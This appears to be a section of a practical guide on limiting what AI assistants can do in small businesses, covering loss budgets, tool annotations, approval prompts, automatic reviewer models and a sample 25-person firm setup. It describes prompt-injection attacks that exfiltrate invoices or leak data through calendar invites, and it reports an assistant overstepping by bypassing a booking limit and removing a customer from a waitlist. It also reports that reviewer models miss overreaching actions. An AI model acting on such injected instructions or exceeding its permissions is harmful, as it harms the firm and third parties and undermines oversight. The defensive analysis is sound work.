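AWS's tiers and POLAR both evaluate one action or sequence at a time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a running total instead. For each action, separate software adds the loss that would probably remain after the firm had recovered what it could, and it refuses any action that would take the total over a limit.

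In the main simulation, 50 purchasing agents work for one company, which has a daily loss budget of $250,000. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order. The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, but the software counts 52% of the value against the budget, because the loss would exceed that share in only about one case in twenty. A $20,000 order therefore uses $10,400 of the budget, which is enough for 24 such orders a day.

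In Mohammadi's test, a supplier's price alert made many agents buy at once. With limits only on each order and each agent's rate of ordering, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the running total, it never did. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. When loss reports reached the breaker late, losses rose to 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone out.

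A twelve-person firm with only two or three assistants still needs a running total if one assistant can repeat an action many times, as with the 50 refunds. The limits on individual orders were safe with ten agents, but in one of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker got a full $1.5 million transfer past those limits by splitting it into smaller orders. Only $459,000 got past the running total.

Several assistants can also make the same mistake together. Mohammadi looked at recorded tests in which agents doing different jobs encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action as a result. If a forged supplier email reaches the owner, the bookkeeper and the sales desk, all three assistants might act on it, so the firm should set one limit that they share.

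The method depends on setting the charges correctly. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs and the software gave no warning. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead, which somebody would soon notice. Charges that are right on an ordinary day can also be wrong in a crisis. When the shared alert cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. These results come from a simulation, and Mohammadi describes the pricing as an open problem.

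A small firm can avoid estimating expected losses by counting every refund or order against the budget at its full value. This is cautious but wastes some of the budget. In Mohammadi's mixed test, counting expected loss let through 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on full value. However, a rule such as "no more than £200 in refunds a week across all assistants" needs no estimates, and the owner can check it against the bank statement. Harms such as a leaked salary review are harder to limit, because no sum can express the loss.

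### Labels on tools

The labels that come with each tool can help a firm decide which actions need approval. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, indicating whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether the assistant can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. An assistant can use these hints to decide when to ask for approval, for example by skipping the prompt for a tool marked read-only.

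*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints or similar annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. The standard tells assistants to assume the worst about the rest, but its maintainers admit that products differ in how strictly they do so. In their post on tool annotations, the maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also warn that the hints "aren't enforcement" and that a server can claim a tool is read-only and then delete files.

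Even an accurate hint gives little information about recovery. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their five classes and compared the results with their own draft labels. They classed read-only tools as "no effect", tools that reach outside as "irreversible", the remaining destructive tools as "hard to recover", and all others as "restorable". No combination of hints translated to "compensable", so all 13 tools with that draft label ended up in a different class.

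The hints and the draft labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools. The hints were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. The more lenient hints are worrying because an assistant that followed them might skip an approval prompt. At Waghmare and Sufi's threshold for asking for approval, 20 tools would have needed approval under the draft labels but not under the hints. Ten of those had the draft label "irreversible" but a read-only hint.

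The draft labels may be wrong too, since Sufi's own review changed about half of those he rated, so the comparison can't show how often hints are wrong. An owner can still reasonably be stricter because of a hint, and ignore any hint that would make the firm more lenient unless someone has tried the tool.

### Tightening the rules after the assistant has read something

A fixed approval rule for each tool misses the danger of combining tools, which Meta's Rule of Two addresses. For example, sending an email is riskier after the assistant has read the ledger. Once a session has read any data, a guard in Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on a permitted list.

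The researchers tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of simulated tasks, working out where it would have required approval. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted hidden instruction. The attack met its goal in 47 of those, and the researchers could tie 29 of the successes to a particular action. They compared the guard with a simple rule that requires approval for every write but no reads, and with one that requires it only for the most severe actions.

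| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Guard that tightens after reading | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule with only nine more prompts, but all 11 depend on treating reading a web page as a way to send data out. That choice is reasonable because ShadowLeak worked that way. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the guard covered 18 of the 29 attacks, the same as the simple rule, with 1,891 approval points.

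A firm can therefore get much of this benefit without the guard. It can require approval before every write and before the assistant opens a web page, or switch off web access wherever the assistant can read private data. The number of extra prompts would depend on the work. In the recordings, all the extra prompts in harmless runs came from tasks in the chat service Slack. An assistant that looks up products online all day would trigger far more.

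The test has large gaps. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by November 2026, and a newer one might fall for different attacks or take different steps. The researchers didn't run the guard live, so they could count where it would have paused but couldn't observe whether a person would have refused or what the assistant would have done next. The 29 attacks also exclude 18 other successful ones that the researchers couldn't tie to a single action.

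The recordings give some idea of how often each rule would interrupt people. The assistant completed 770 of the harmless runs successfully, and under the guard only 119 of those would have needed no approval. Saving copies first would have removed only one approval point from the harmless runs, because few of the changes in these tasks were edits to private files that a copy could restore.

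## What approval prompts and tighter settings cost

Every approval prompt takes someone's time, and a tired reviewer may give little protection. In tests, people caught from about 5% to 76% of the bad requests they were shown. Narrower access also has drawbacks, and if a firm ignores those drawbacks, staff may quietly switch the controls off.

### The costs of narrow access

Tighter settings take time to set up. Someone has to find the overshared folders, choose the scopes and decide which tools to block, and in a small firm that person already has other work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed a much simpler setup. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Those who approved every action spent 142 seconds answering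 18 prompts. Another group first set four standing rules, such as whether the assistant should ask before spending money. They answered 10.9 prompts on average and spent 129 seconds, including setup, but the 13-second difference could be chance. The time saved would presumably grow over a longer period. Yan didn't study connectors or folder permissions, which take far longer to set up than four rules, so an owner would do well to time the first one before planning the rest.

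Narrow settings also block legitimate requests. An assistant that can open only the finance and customer sites won't find a roofing contract that the owner saved elsewhere, and it may answer confidently without it. In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action also refused 5.9% of the actions the tasks required.

Tighter settings also mean that somebody has to grant more access whenever the work changes. Parkinson and colleagues argue that people tend to approve broad increases to get on with the job, though they don't measure how often. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests standing approvals for routine operations, each tied to a specific command or resource and easy to revoke. The building-supplies firm could give one to its fixed-wording delivery notice, but a standing approval for "all email" would remove human review from every email the assistant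 sends.

Prompts interrupt work too. One programmer complained to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that 720 out of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent would have needed a person's approval. At 16 seconds each, those approvals would take 3.2 hours, not counting the time people need to get back to what they were doing. If a prompt appears at night, the job waits until morning.

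People who tire of approval prompts find ways around them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of its coding agent's users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. Weak user review was a factor in 105, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval of everything.

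These figures cover programmers who loosened a tool's settings, not office staff who gave up on the firm's assistant and pasted customer records into a personal account. That would be worse, because the firm can't restrict the personal account or see what went into it. An owner who tightens the settings should ask staff a few weeks later what they can no longer do and what they are using instead.

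### What broad access buys

Broad access may give better answers, as well as the quick start that vendors promise. If the bookkeeper asks why a customer has stopped paying, an assistant that can read the sales folder may find a complaint about a late delivery. With access only to the ledger, it would find just an unpaid invoice.

The value of this is hard to estimate. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted automatic approval produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. But that figure reflects fewer interruptions, not wider access to data, and the people who adopted the mode may already have been more productive.

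A firm can test the value of access more directly by writing down twenty questions that staff actually ask, putting them to the assistant with narrow access, and adding a folder only where the lack of it led to a bad answer.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of the coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, a figure often cited in discussions of approval fatigue. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

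Neither number shows carelessness by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who reads nothing approves 100%, so the overall rate barely distinguishes them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, a higher share than the human users of Claude Code approved. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a sign that the reviewer doesn't get in the way.

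Anthropic also reports a more telling result, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole jobs but 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do push back when they are given something they can judge. It isn't conclusive evidence that they approve individual requests carelessly, because there are many reasons to dislike a plan and few to refuse a harmless command. To measure carelessness, researchers have to know which requests were bad and count how many of them people approved.

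### How many bad requests people catch

Anthropic ran the largest such test, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner looking at the firm's ledger. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low figure, since the company was about to replace manual approval as the default. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout.

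People did much better in a smaller study with tasks closer to office work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

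With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds. With the exact details of the action, they approved 43%. When the prompt also included the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 33% and took 38.6 seconds. A fourth version organized the same facts around the consequence, stating in one sentence what the file contained and where it was about to go. With this version, volunteers approved 24% and took 33.2 seconds. The drop from 33% to 24% may be due to chance, but the gap between the first and fourth versions is large. Wrong refusals also rose, from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the fourth version.

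| Reviewers | Bad requests | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, coding (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% overall, about 5% after 50 prompts |
| Volunteers, conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Volunteers, prompt built around the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 in 12 | 76% |
| People outside software, simulated day (Yan) | 7 in 18 | 60% |

The rates in the lower rows are probably too optimistic for daily work. People learn to look for bad requests when half of them are bad, and twelve decisions aren't enough to tire anyone. A bookkeeper who has approved 400 good reminders in a row is more like the coding testers.

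"Bad" also means different things in these studies. Yan counted any action the user hadn't asked for, and some of these were arguably helpful. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was away.

The group with standing rules did worse, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions. They could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, though that setting would have stopped every unrequested look at bank records and messages without blocking anything the tasks needed.

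Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 programmers about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain more powerful access more carefully. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, though read-only access can be enough to cause a leak.

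### Approval by a second model

Automatic approval uses another model to review actions. Anthropic's check for Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything. For the rest, a second model reads the user's messages and the proposed tool call. It doesn't see the first model's explanations or the text that the tools returned, so neither those explanations nor a hostile email can influence it directly. It gives a quick verdict first and, if that is to block the call, reasons at more length before deciding.

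Both vendors have published error rates for their coding agents:

| Test | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user asked | 17% | |
| Claude Code, 1,000 invented data thefts | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% | |
| OpenAI's Codex, requests that users had approved | | 0.9% at most |
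| OpenAI's Codex, invented actions beyond what the user asked | 9.7% | |

The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic test of wrong approvals, but it is also the least certain figure. It is based on nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate also partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The quick verdict alone would have missed only 6.6% of those actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones.

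In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A programmer who asks an assistant to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't agreed to erase its history. In an office, an owner might ask an assistant to "tidy the customer list" and lose the records of every customer who hasn't ordered this year.

In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask in three, which is far less of a burden than 720 prompts. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers managed to mislead the reviewer, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

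The results look much worse in a test built to be difficult. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check wrongly allowed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, many of them as ordinary file edits. Ambiguous cases are rarer in daily work, so 81% isn't an everyday miss rate, though everyday requests such as "chase the overdue invoices" can also be fairly ambiguous.

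On this evidence, the automatic check works better than a tired reviewer but probably worse than an attentive one. Anthropic similarly calls the mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action. All of these tests involved coding agents, so they don't show how often the check in Cowork would catch a reminder addressed to the wrong customer.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

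A simple rule helps to decide where prompts belong. A prompt pays for itself when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the prompt.

A prompt that takes 20 seconds of an employee's time at $36 an hour costs $0.20. If one action in 1,000 is a mistake and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the prompt saves money only if the average mistake would cost more than $0.20 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $400. If a tired reviewer catches only one mistake in ten, that threshold rises to $2,000.

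These values are illustrative, and p is the hardest to estimate. If the bookkeeper checks 300 drafts and finds no errors, p could still be as high as 1%. c also includes wrong refusals. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one request in twelve and each refusal wastes two minutes, that adds about $0.10 per prompt and raises the $400 to $600.

A firm can also use the rule to decide whether a better prompt is worth the extra reading time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt built around the consequence took 16.9 seconds longer than the conventional one and caught another 31% of unsafe requests. At the same wage and p, the extra time is worth it for losses above about $550, so the longer prompt is clearly worthwhile for a payment to a supplier but not worthwhile for a calendar entry.

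Trivial prompts can also make important ones less effective. Suppose one payment a day could lose the firm $20,000, again with p at 1 in 1,000. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of mistakes, the prompt for that payment is worth $3.40. If the catch rate drops to 5% after fifty trivial prompts, it is worth $1. The trivial prompts then take up the reviewer's time and also cost the firm $2.40 in lost protection.

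### When the firm can undo the action

For a restorable action, the loss depends on whether somebody notices in time. L becomes

dR + (1 − d)L

where d is the chance of noticing before the recovery period ends and R is the cost of the repair. Suppose the assistant moves a file to the trash, putting it back costs $15 of somebody's time, and losing it for good costs $2,000. If the firm notices 95% of such mistakes in time, the average loss is 0.95 × $15 + 0.05 × $2,000, or about $114. That is well under $400, so the action doesn't need a prompt.

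The answer changes as d falls:

| Chance of noticing in time (d) | Average loss | Does a prompt pay if the reviewer catches half? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $114 | No |
| 90% | $214 | No |
| 80% | $412 | Yes, barely |
| 50% | $1,008 | Yes |
| 33% | $1,338 | Yes |

The last row describes the firm that reviews deletions every 90 days but keeps deleted files in the trash for only 30. If a tired reviewer catches one mistake in ten, the prompt costs more than it saves in every row, because the average loss is always below $2,000.

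Raising d usually costs less than adding prompts. Having the bookkeeper check the trash for five minutes every Friday costs $3 a week, the same as 15 prompts, and leaves plenty of time to restore files before they disappear.

### When one loss could close the firm

Average savings are a poor guide when a single loss could end the business. Suppose the assistant takes 80 actions each working day, or 20,000 a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $300,000 loss that the firm could not survive. If a reviewer catches half of these errors, a prompt saves $0.15 per action on average and costs $0.20, so under the rule, the firm would leave it out. Without prompts, though, the firm has about a 2% chance of such a loss each year.

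But the firm has about a 2% chance of closing each year and about an 18% chance over ten years. An insurer covering a thousand such firms could treat the average loss as a running cost, but the owner of a single firm can't.

An approval prompt doesn't reduce this risk enough either. With q at 0.5, it only halves the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, and 80 prompts a day would soon push q well below 0.5. For losses of this size, the firm should block the action or cap it at an amount it could survive, regardless of the break-even rule.

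### Should a person review everything?

At a conference on 21 October 2026, US government officials disagreed about keeping a person involved at every step (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that "[The] human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could do this after staff cuts and with limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, then report back.

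Three arguments support Phogat's position. A person may know things that aren't in any system, such as that Harlow's owner has just died and a reminder should wait. Someone also has to answer for what the firm sends out, which is easier if someone saw it first. And the automatic checks miss things, including 17% of the actions in Anthropic's most realistic test.

AWS warns that sending every action to a person for review produces rubber-stamp approvals, and the coding testers' results after 50 prompts look much like rubber-stamping. A firm can have a person review every action and still catch only one dangerous request in twenty.

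The two officials may disagree less than they seem to. MeriTalk doesn't report whether Phogat wants a person to approve each tool call or only to stay in charge of the process. Rojas wants tighter access than many small firms have now, and said he would not give an agent the same privileges he has.

Whether a small firm can review every message its assistant sends depends mostly on volume. An owner can and should read all of them at ten a day, but nobody will keep reading 200 a day properly. A firm of twelve also can't staff the continuous monitoring that Rojas relies on, so it has to rely more on the other part of his answer, tight access, and reserve its few approval prompts for actions involving money and messages that leave the firm.

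## A worked configuration for a 25-person firm

Suppose the building-supplies firm has 25 employees. It keeps its email and files with Microsoft, runs an accounting package and a customer database, and has no security staff. The office manager looks after the computers on top of other work. The owner wants an assistant to sort the inbox, draft replies, chase overdue invoices, tidy the shared files and schedule meetings.

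The firm uses two AI products because small plans such as ChatGPT Business and Claude Team mostly have one setting per tool for everybody. Tidying needs a tool that moves files, and switching it on for the office manager would also switch it on for the sales desk. Staff use the everyday product, which can read files but not change them. The back-office product has only two logins, one for reminders and one for tidying, and each can open only what its job needs. The products have to come from different vendors because Microsoft's consent covers a vendor's app across the whole firm, so with one vendor the permission to write files could end up in every employee's access token.

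| Job | Account | Scopes | Enabled actions | Automatic, with caps | Needs approval | Blocked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the inbox, draft replies | Each employee's everyday account | Mail.ReadWrite | Read, categorise, save a draft | Reading; 50 categories and 20 drafts a day | Nothing, as the employee sends each draft | Send, forward, move, delete, change settings, open web pages | Clear the category, delete the draft |
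| Chase overdue invoices | Reminders account with an empty mailbox, plus a read-only login to the accounts | Mail.ReadWrite; read access to sales invoices and customers | Read unpaid invoices, save a draft | Reading; 30 drafts in a weekly run | Nothing, as the bookkeeper sends each draft | Send, change an invoice, refund, edit bank details, open web pages | Delete the draft |
| Tidy shared files | Tidying account that can open one folder | Files.ReadWrite.All | List, read, rename, move | 200 files a month, all within that folder | The list of proposed moves | Delete, edit contents, share, empty the recycle bin, open web pages | Move files back using a saved list |
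| Schedule meetings | Each employee's everyday account | Calendars.ReadWrite | Read the calendar, create an entry | Reading only | Each new entry | Change or cancel entries, share the calendar, use outside booking sites | Delete the entry and write to any guests |

Only the file cap is a hard limit, because the office manager puts no more than 200 files in the folder. A small plan may have no counter for categories or drafts, so those limits are only the numbers staff should expect, and a much higher number means something has gone wrong. The firm can accept this because a person can clear a category from hundreds of messages at once, and an unwanted draft does no harm until someone sends it.

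None of the jobs runs on a schedule, so someone has to start each one. This means no results are ready when the office opens on Monday, but someone is there if a job goes wrong.

### Sorting the inbox

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Five other agencies co-wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The firm can avoid such broad access by connecting the assistant to each employee's own account, provided the connector doesn't also request access to colleagues' shared mailboxes.

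The assistant categorises messages but leaves them in the inbox. If it wrongly labels a complaint as "supplier", someone will probably still see it there, whereas in a "Suppliers" folder it could sit unread for a week. The drawback is that categorising messages doesn't clear the employee's inbox.

Many of the firm's enquiries come from people it has never dealt with, so it can't follow the recommendation in an advice column in the Israeli outlet ynet never to let a connected assistant process messages from unverified sources. The firm has to assume that hostile text will reach the assistant, and remove the ways the assistant could send data out. Web access is therefore off, and staff have to look up a product's specification in an ordinary browser.

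The assistant is not connected to the customer database because none of the four jobs strictly needs it. An employee can add the delivery date to a draft before sending it. The drafts would be better if the assistant could look up orders, and a read-only connection might be reasonable later.

### Chasing invoices from an empty mailbox

The bookkeeper runs this job as the two separate sessions described earlier. In the second session, Outlook's permission to save drafts also lets the assistant read mail. On a small plan, the firm can't switch off reading for one person, but a separate, empty mailbox has much the same effect.

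In the first session, the assistant reads customers' email in the everyday product and lists disputes and promised payment dates. The bookkeeper checks the list and copies it into the back-office product, where the assistant uses the reminders account to read the unpaid invoices and save draft reminders in that account's mailbox. The bookkeeper opens the mailbox, checks that each invoice is still unpaid, and sends the reminders.

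Customers' replies would bring outside text into the empty mailbox, so a rule in the mail system redirects anything sent to the reminders address to the bookkeeper. The office manager tests the rule by emailing the address from a personal account. Some outside text can still reach the assistant through the ledger, for example in an order reference that a customer typed. Because the assistant can't send anything, the worst likely result is an odd draft.

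The accounting login should cover sales invoices and customer details but not payroll or the bank feed. If the accounting software has no role with those limits, the bookkeeper can export a list of unpaid invoices each week and upload that instead.

This arrangement is clumsier than the vendors' own. In Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, one prompt produces a 30-day cash forecast and a reminder for each late payer, with a friendly tone for customers who usually pay on time and a firmer one for those who often pay late. The building-supplies firm can still vary the tone, since the ledger contains payment history, but it can't produce the forecast, which needs the bank balance. It also gives up the tutorial's Monday brief. That job reads the accounts, the customer database, the calendar and the inbox, then posts a summary in Slack, which combines private data, text from strangers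 and an outgoing message in one session.

Some of the reminders don't need a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping the task. Many accounting packages can send a standard first reminder on a fixed day, so the assistant only has to handle customers whose history matters.

### Tidying one folder at a time

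Once a month, the office manager moves up to 200 files into a folder called "To tidy", which is all the tidying account can open. Despite its broad name, the Files.ReadWrite.All scope covers only what the account can reach, because the access is delegated. After the tidying, the office manager disconnects the account until the next month.

The assistant first lists the moves and renames it proposes, and the office manager reads the list before letting it start. People seem to judge a plan better than a series of single requests, as Anthropic's rejection rates suggested. The assistant can still depart from the approved list, but the folder limits the damage if it does.

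ynet warns that an assistant trying to tidy a shared folder may delete colleagues' files. Here the delete tool is off, and anything the assistant considers a duplicate goes into a subfolder called "Probably not needed". A person empties that subfolder a month later, which means the firm pays for some storage it doesn't need and the clutter takes longer to disappear.

A file can pick up the sharing settings of its new folder, so moving a quotation into a folder that a customer can open could disclose it. All the subfolders therefore have the same permissions, and the office manager moves the finished set back by hand. Before each run, the office manager exports a list of every file's name and location, because undoing 200 moves from memory would be impractical.

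A firm that doesn't want to pay for a second product can drop this job and copy the invoice reminders into Outlook by hand, which is less convenient but only slightly less secure.

### Why every new meeting needs approval

An assistant with calendar permission can message outsiders through meeting invitations, even if its email access is blocked. It could follow a hidden instruction to invite a stranger to a meeting and put the list of debtors in the description.

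Ideally, the assistant would create calendar entries without guests automatically and ask before creating the others. But the settings on a small plan apply to the whole tool and can't depend on the guest list, so a person has to approve every new entry. Each approval takes perhaps ten seconds, the least of any prompt in the configuration. In ChatGPT, where Outlook's email and calendar are separate apps, the firm can choose "Allow read actions" for the calendar without adding prompts to email drafting. In Claude Cowork, "Needs approval" may not mean approval by a person, so the owner has to remove automatic approval from the menu and test the result. If the assistant creates a test entry without asking anyone, the firm blocks the tool and has staff write invitations themselves.

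The assistant sees only the calendar of the person asking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings as another example of excess permission. With this limit, finding a time for six colleagues takes longer, though staff can still check each other's free time in Outlook.

Outside booking sites stay off limits because of an incident in Australia. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an assistant booking gym classes bypassed the limit on how early customers could reserve and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved that, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. If the firm's assistant did the same with a delivery slot at a supplier's warehouse, another builder would lose the slot and the firm couldn't give it back.

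### The order of work

The office manager starts by listing what is already connected. Microsoft Entra shows which apps have consent, and the accounting package and customer database may have their own lists. None of these will show an employee who pastes customer records into a personal account. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. It also says the NCSC advises finding out why people use them and encouraging open discussion. The office manager should ask everyone which AI tools they use and why, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

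The firm next cleans up file sharing, using the searches from a recent joiner's account described earlier. This should happen before the assistant is turned on, because every employee's assistant would otherwise inherit the old sharing permissions on the first day. Firms may want to postpone this step because it is dull and the assistant works without it.

The firm then turns on the everyday product for five people, with read-only access. ChatGPT Business enables apps by default, so the administrator has to disable the ones the firm doesn't need, up to 25 at a time. For apps with a "Manage domains" setting, the administrator also enters the firm's email domain. If that setting is left blank, employees can connect accounts from any domain, including personal mailboxes.

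In Claude, the owner adds each connector and then configures its tools. Anthropic notes that the tools may not appear until the owner connects their own account. The owner should use their everyday account for this, not the administrator account, and can disconnect it afterwards. By default, employees on the Team plan can also request connectors. Approving a request adds the connector for the whole organisation, not just for the person who asked.

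After each change, someone tests one thing the assistant should be able to do and one it shouldn't, using a fresh request, as OpenAI recommends. To check read access, they might ask "find the current price list for roof tiles" and "what do we pay drivers?" The permitted request matters because the forbidden one would also fail if the connection were broken.

Forbidden actions are harder to test. If someone asks the assistant to email the owner and it declines, it may still be able to send email and could do so the next time someone asks. The office manager should also check in Entra that the app doesn't have the Mail.Send permission, and in the assistant's settings that the sending tool is off. OpenAI warns administrators not to broaden permissions or enable unwanted actions just to make a control appear, which is easy to do when settings seem to contradict each other.

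Drafts come next, then categories and file moves. Calendar entries come last because they can leave the firm.

### What would justify each step

The firm should decide in advance what would justify giving the assistant more access. Otherwise the decision tends to depend on how people in the office feel, and they usually feel good after two weeks without an accident. The thresholds below are judgements, and another owner might choose different ones.

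| Step | Evidence needed first | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, for five people | The firm has listed old connections, and a recent joiner's searches find nothing they shouldn't | A forbidden file appears in an answer |
| Reading, for everyone | Two weeks of use, with useful answers to most of twenty real questions | The same |
| Drafts | Entra shows no permission to send | A message goes out that nobody sent |
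| Categories and file moves | 100 checked drafts without a serious mistake, and a successful restore drill | Repairing one run takes more than two hours |
| Calendar entries | A test entry waits for a person in every mode that staff use | An entry appears without approval |
| Automatic reminders in fixed wording | 300 checked reminders without a serious mistake, and software that fixes the text and the address | One reminder reaches the wrong customer |

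The numbers 100 and 300 are based on the same arithmetic as the earlier example of 30 firms without a loss. Finding no serious mistakes in 100 drafts suggests a rate below about 3%, and finding none in 300 suggests a rate below about 1%. At 30 reminders a week, the firm reaches 300 drafts in ten weeks. If the bookkeeper finds one serious mistake, the firm needs roughly 470 drafts in total to support the same 1% limit.

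This assumes that the bookkeeper notices every mistake, but the studies of approval prompts suggest this is unlikely. The owner can test it by mixing five faulty reminders with the real drafts. The bookkeeper should agree to the test beforehand but need not know when it will happen. If the bookkeeper misses two of the five, the 300 clean drafts are much weaker evidence of accuracy. The owner should remove any faulty reminders the bookkeeper missed before the bookkeeper starts sending.

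The count should restart when the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, but vendors do this often enough that some firms would never complete it. This favours limits that don't depend on the model. If the wording is fixed and the address is stored, a new model can still pick the wrong invoice, but it can't write its own message to a stranger.

### Owners, expiry dates and leavers

The firm keeps a spreadsheet with a row for each connection, listing its purpose, the account and scopes it uses, its owner, its expiry date and where to revoke it. The owner is a named employee who uses the connection, so the bookkeeper owns the reminders account. The firm is still responsible for what the assistant does, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out to organisations that deploy agents.

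Each connector needs an expiry date because one that can renew its token won't lose access on its own. The firm might allow six months for read-only connectors and three for any that can write. On the expiry date, the office manager disconnects the service unless its owner asks to keep it.

ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* also recommends named owners and time limits for access. Its author works for JumpCloud, which sells identity-management tools, and cites the company's survey of 800 IT leaders. A quarter of the organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. A vendor's survey isn't strong evidence, but the drop is consistent with how such rules tend to be relaxed over time. The article recommends requiring approval for changes to supplier bank details. This firm blocks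 the assistant from making them, because a reviewer who checks the change against a forged invoice may approve the forged account number.

Vendors add actions to existing connectors, so once a month the office manager compares the list of tools with a saved screenshot. In ChatGPT, the "Disable new actions" setting keeps most new actions from becoming available unexpectedly.

When someone leaves, closing their Microsoft account ends their access to mail and files, but it may not end a connection they made to the accounting package or customer database, because those systems issue their own tokens. The office manager searches the spreadsheet for the leaver's name, removes their seat in the assistant, changes any shared login they knew, and finds a new owner for any agent they built. An agent connected through the leaver's account will probably stop working, so it is better to check on their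 last day than to discover the problem at the end of the month.

### Logs and revocation

The logs on the small assistant plans are of little use to this firm, so it relies on logs from the services where changes happen. The separate accounts make the assistant's actions identifiable in those logs, because anything the tidying account did was the assistant's work.

The office manager should test this before it's needed by having the assistant rename one file and then looking for the change in Microsoft's log. The manager should also note how long the entry takes to appear and how long the service keeps it. If the log is kept for only 30 days, the entries for a mistake made months earlier will be gone by the time someone finds it at year end.

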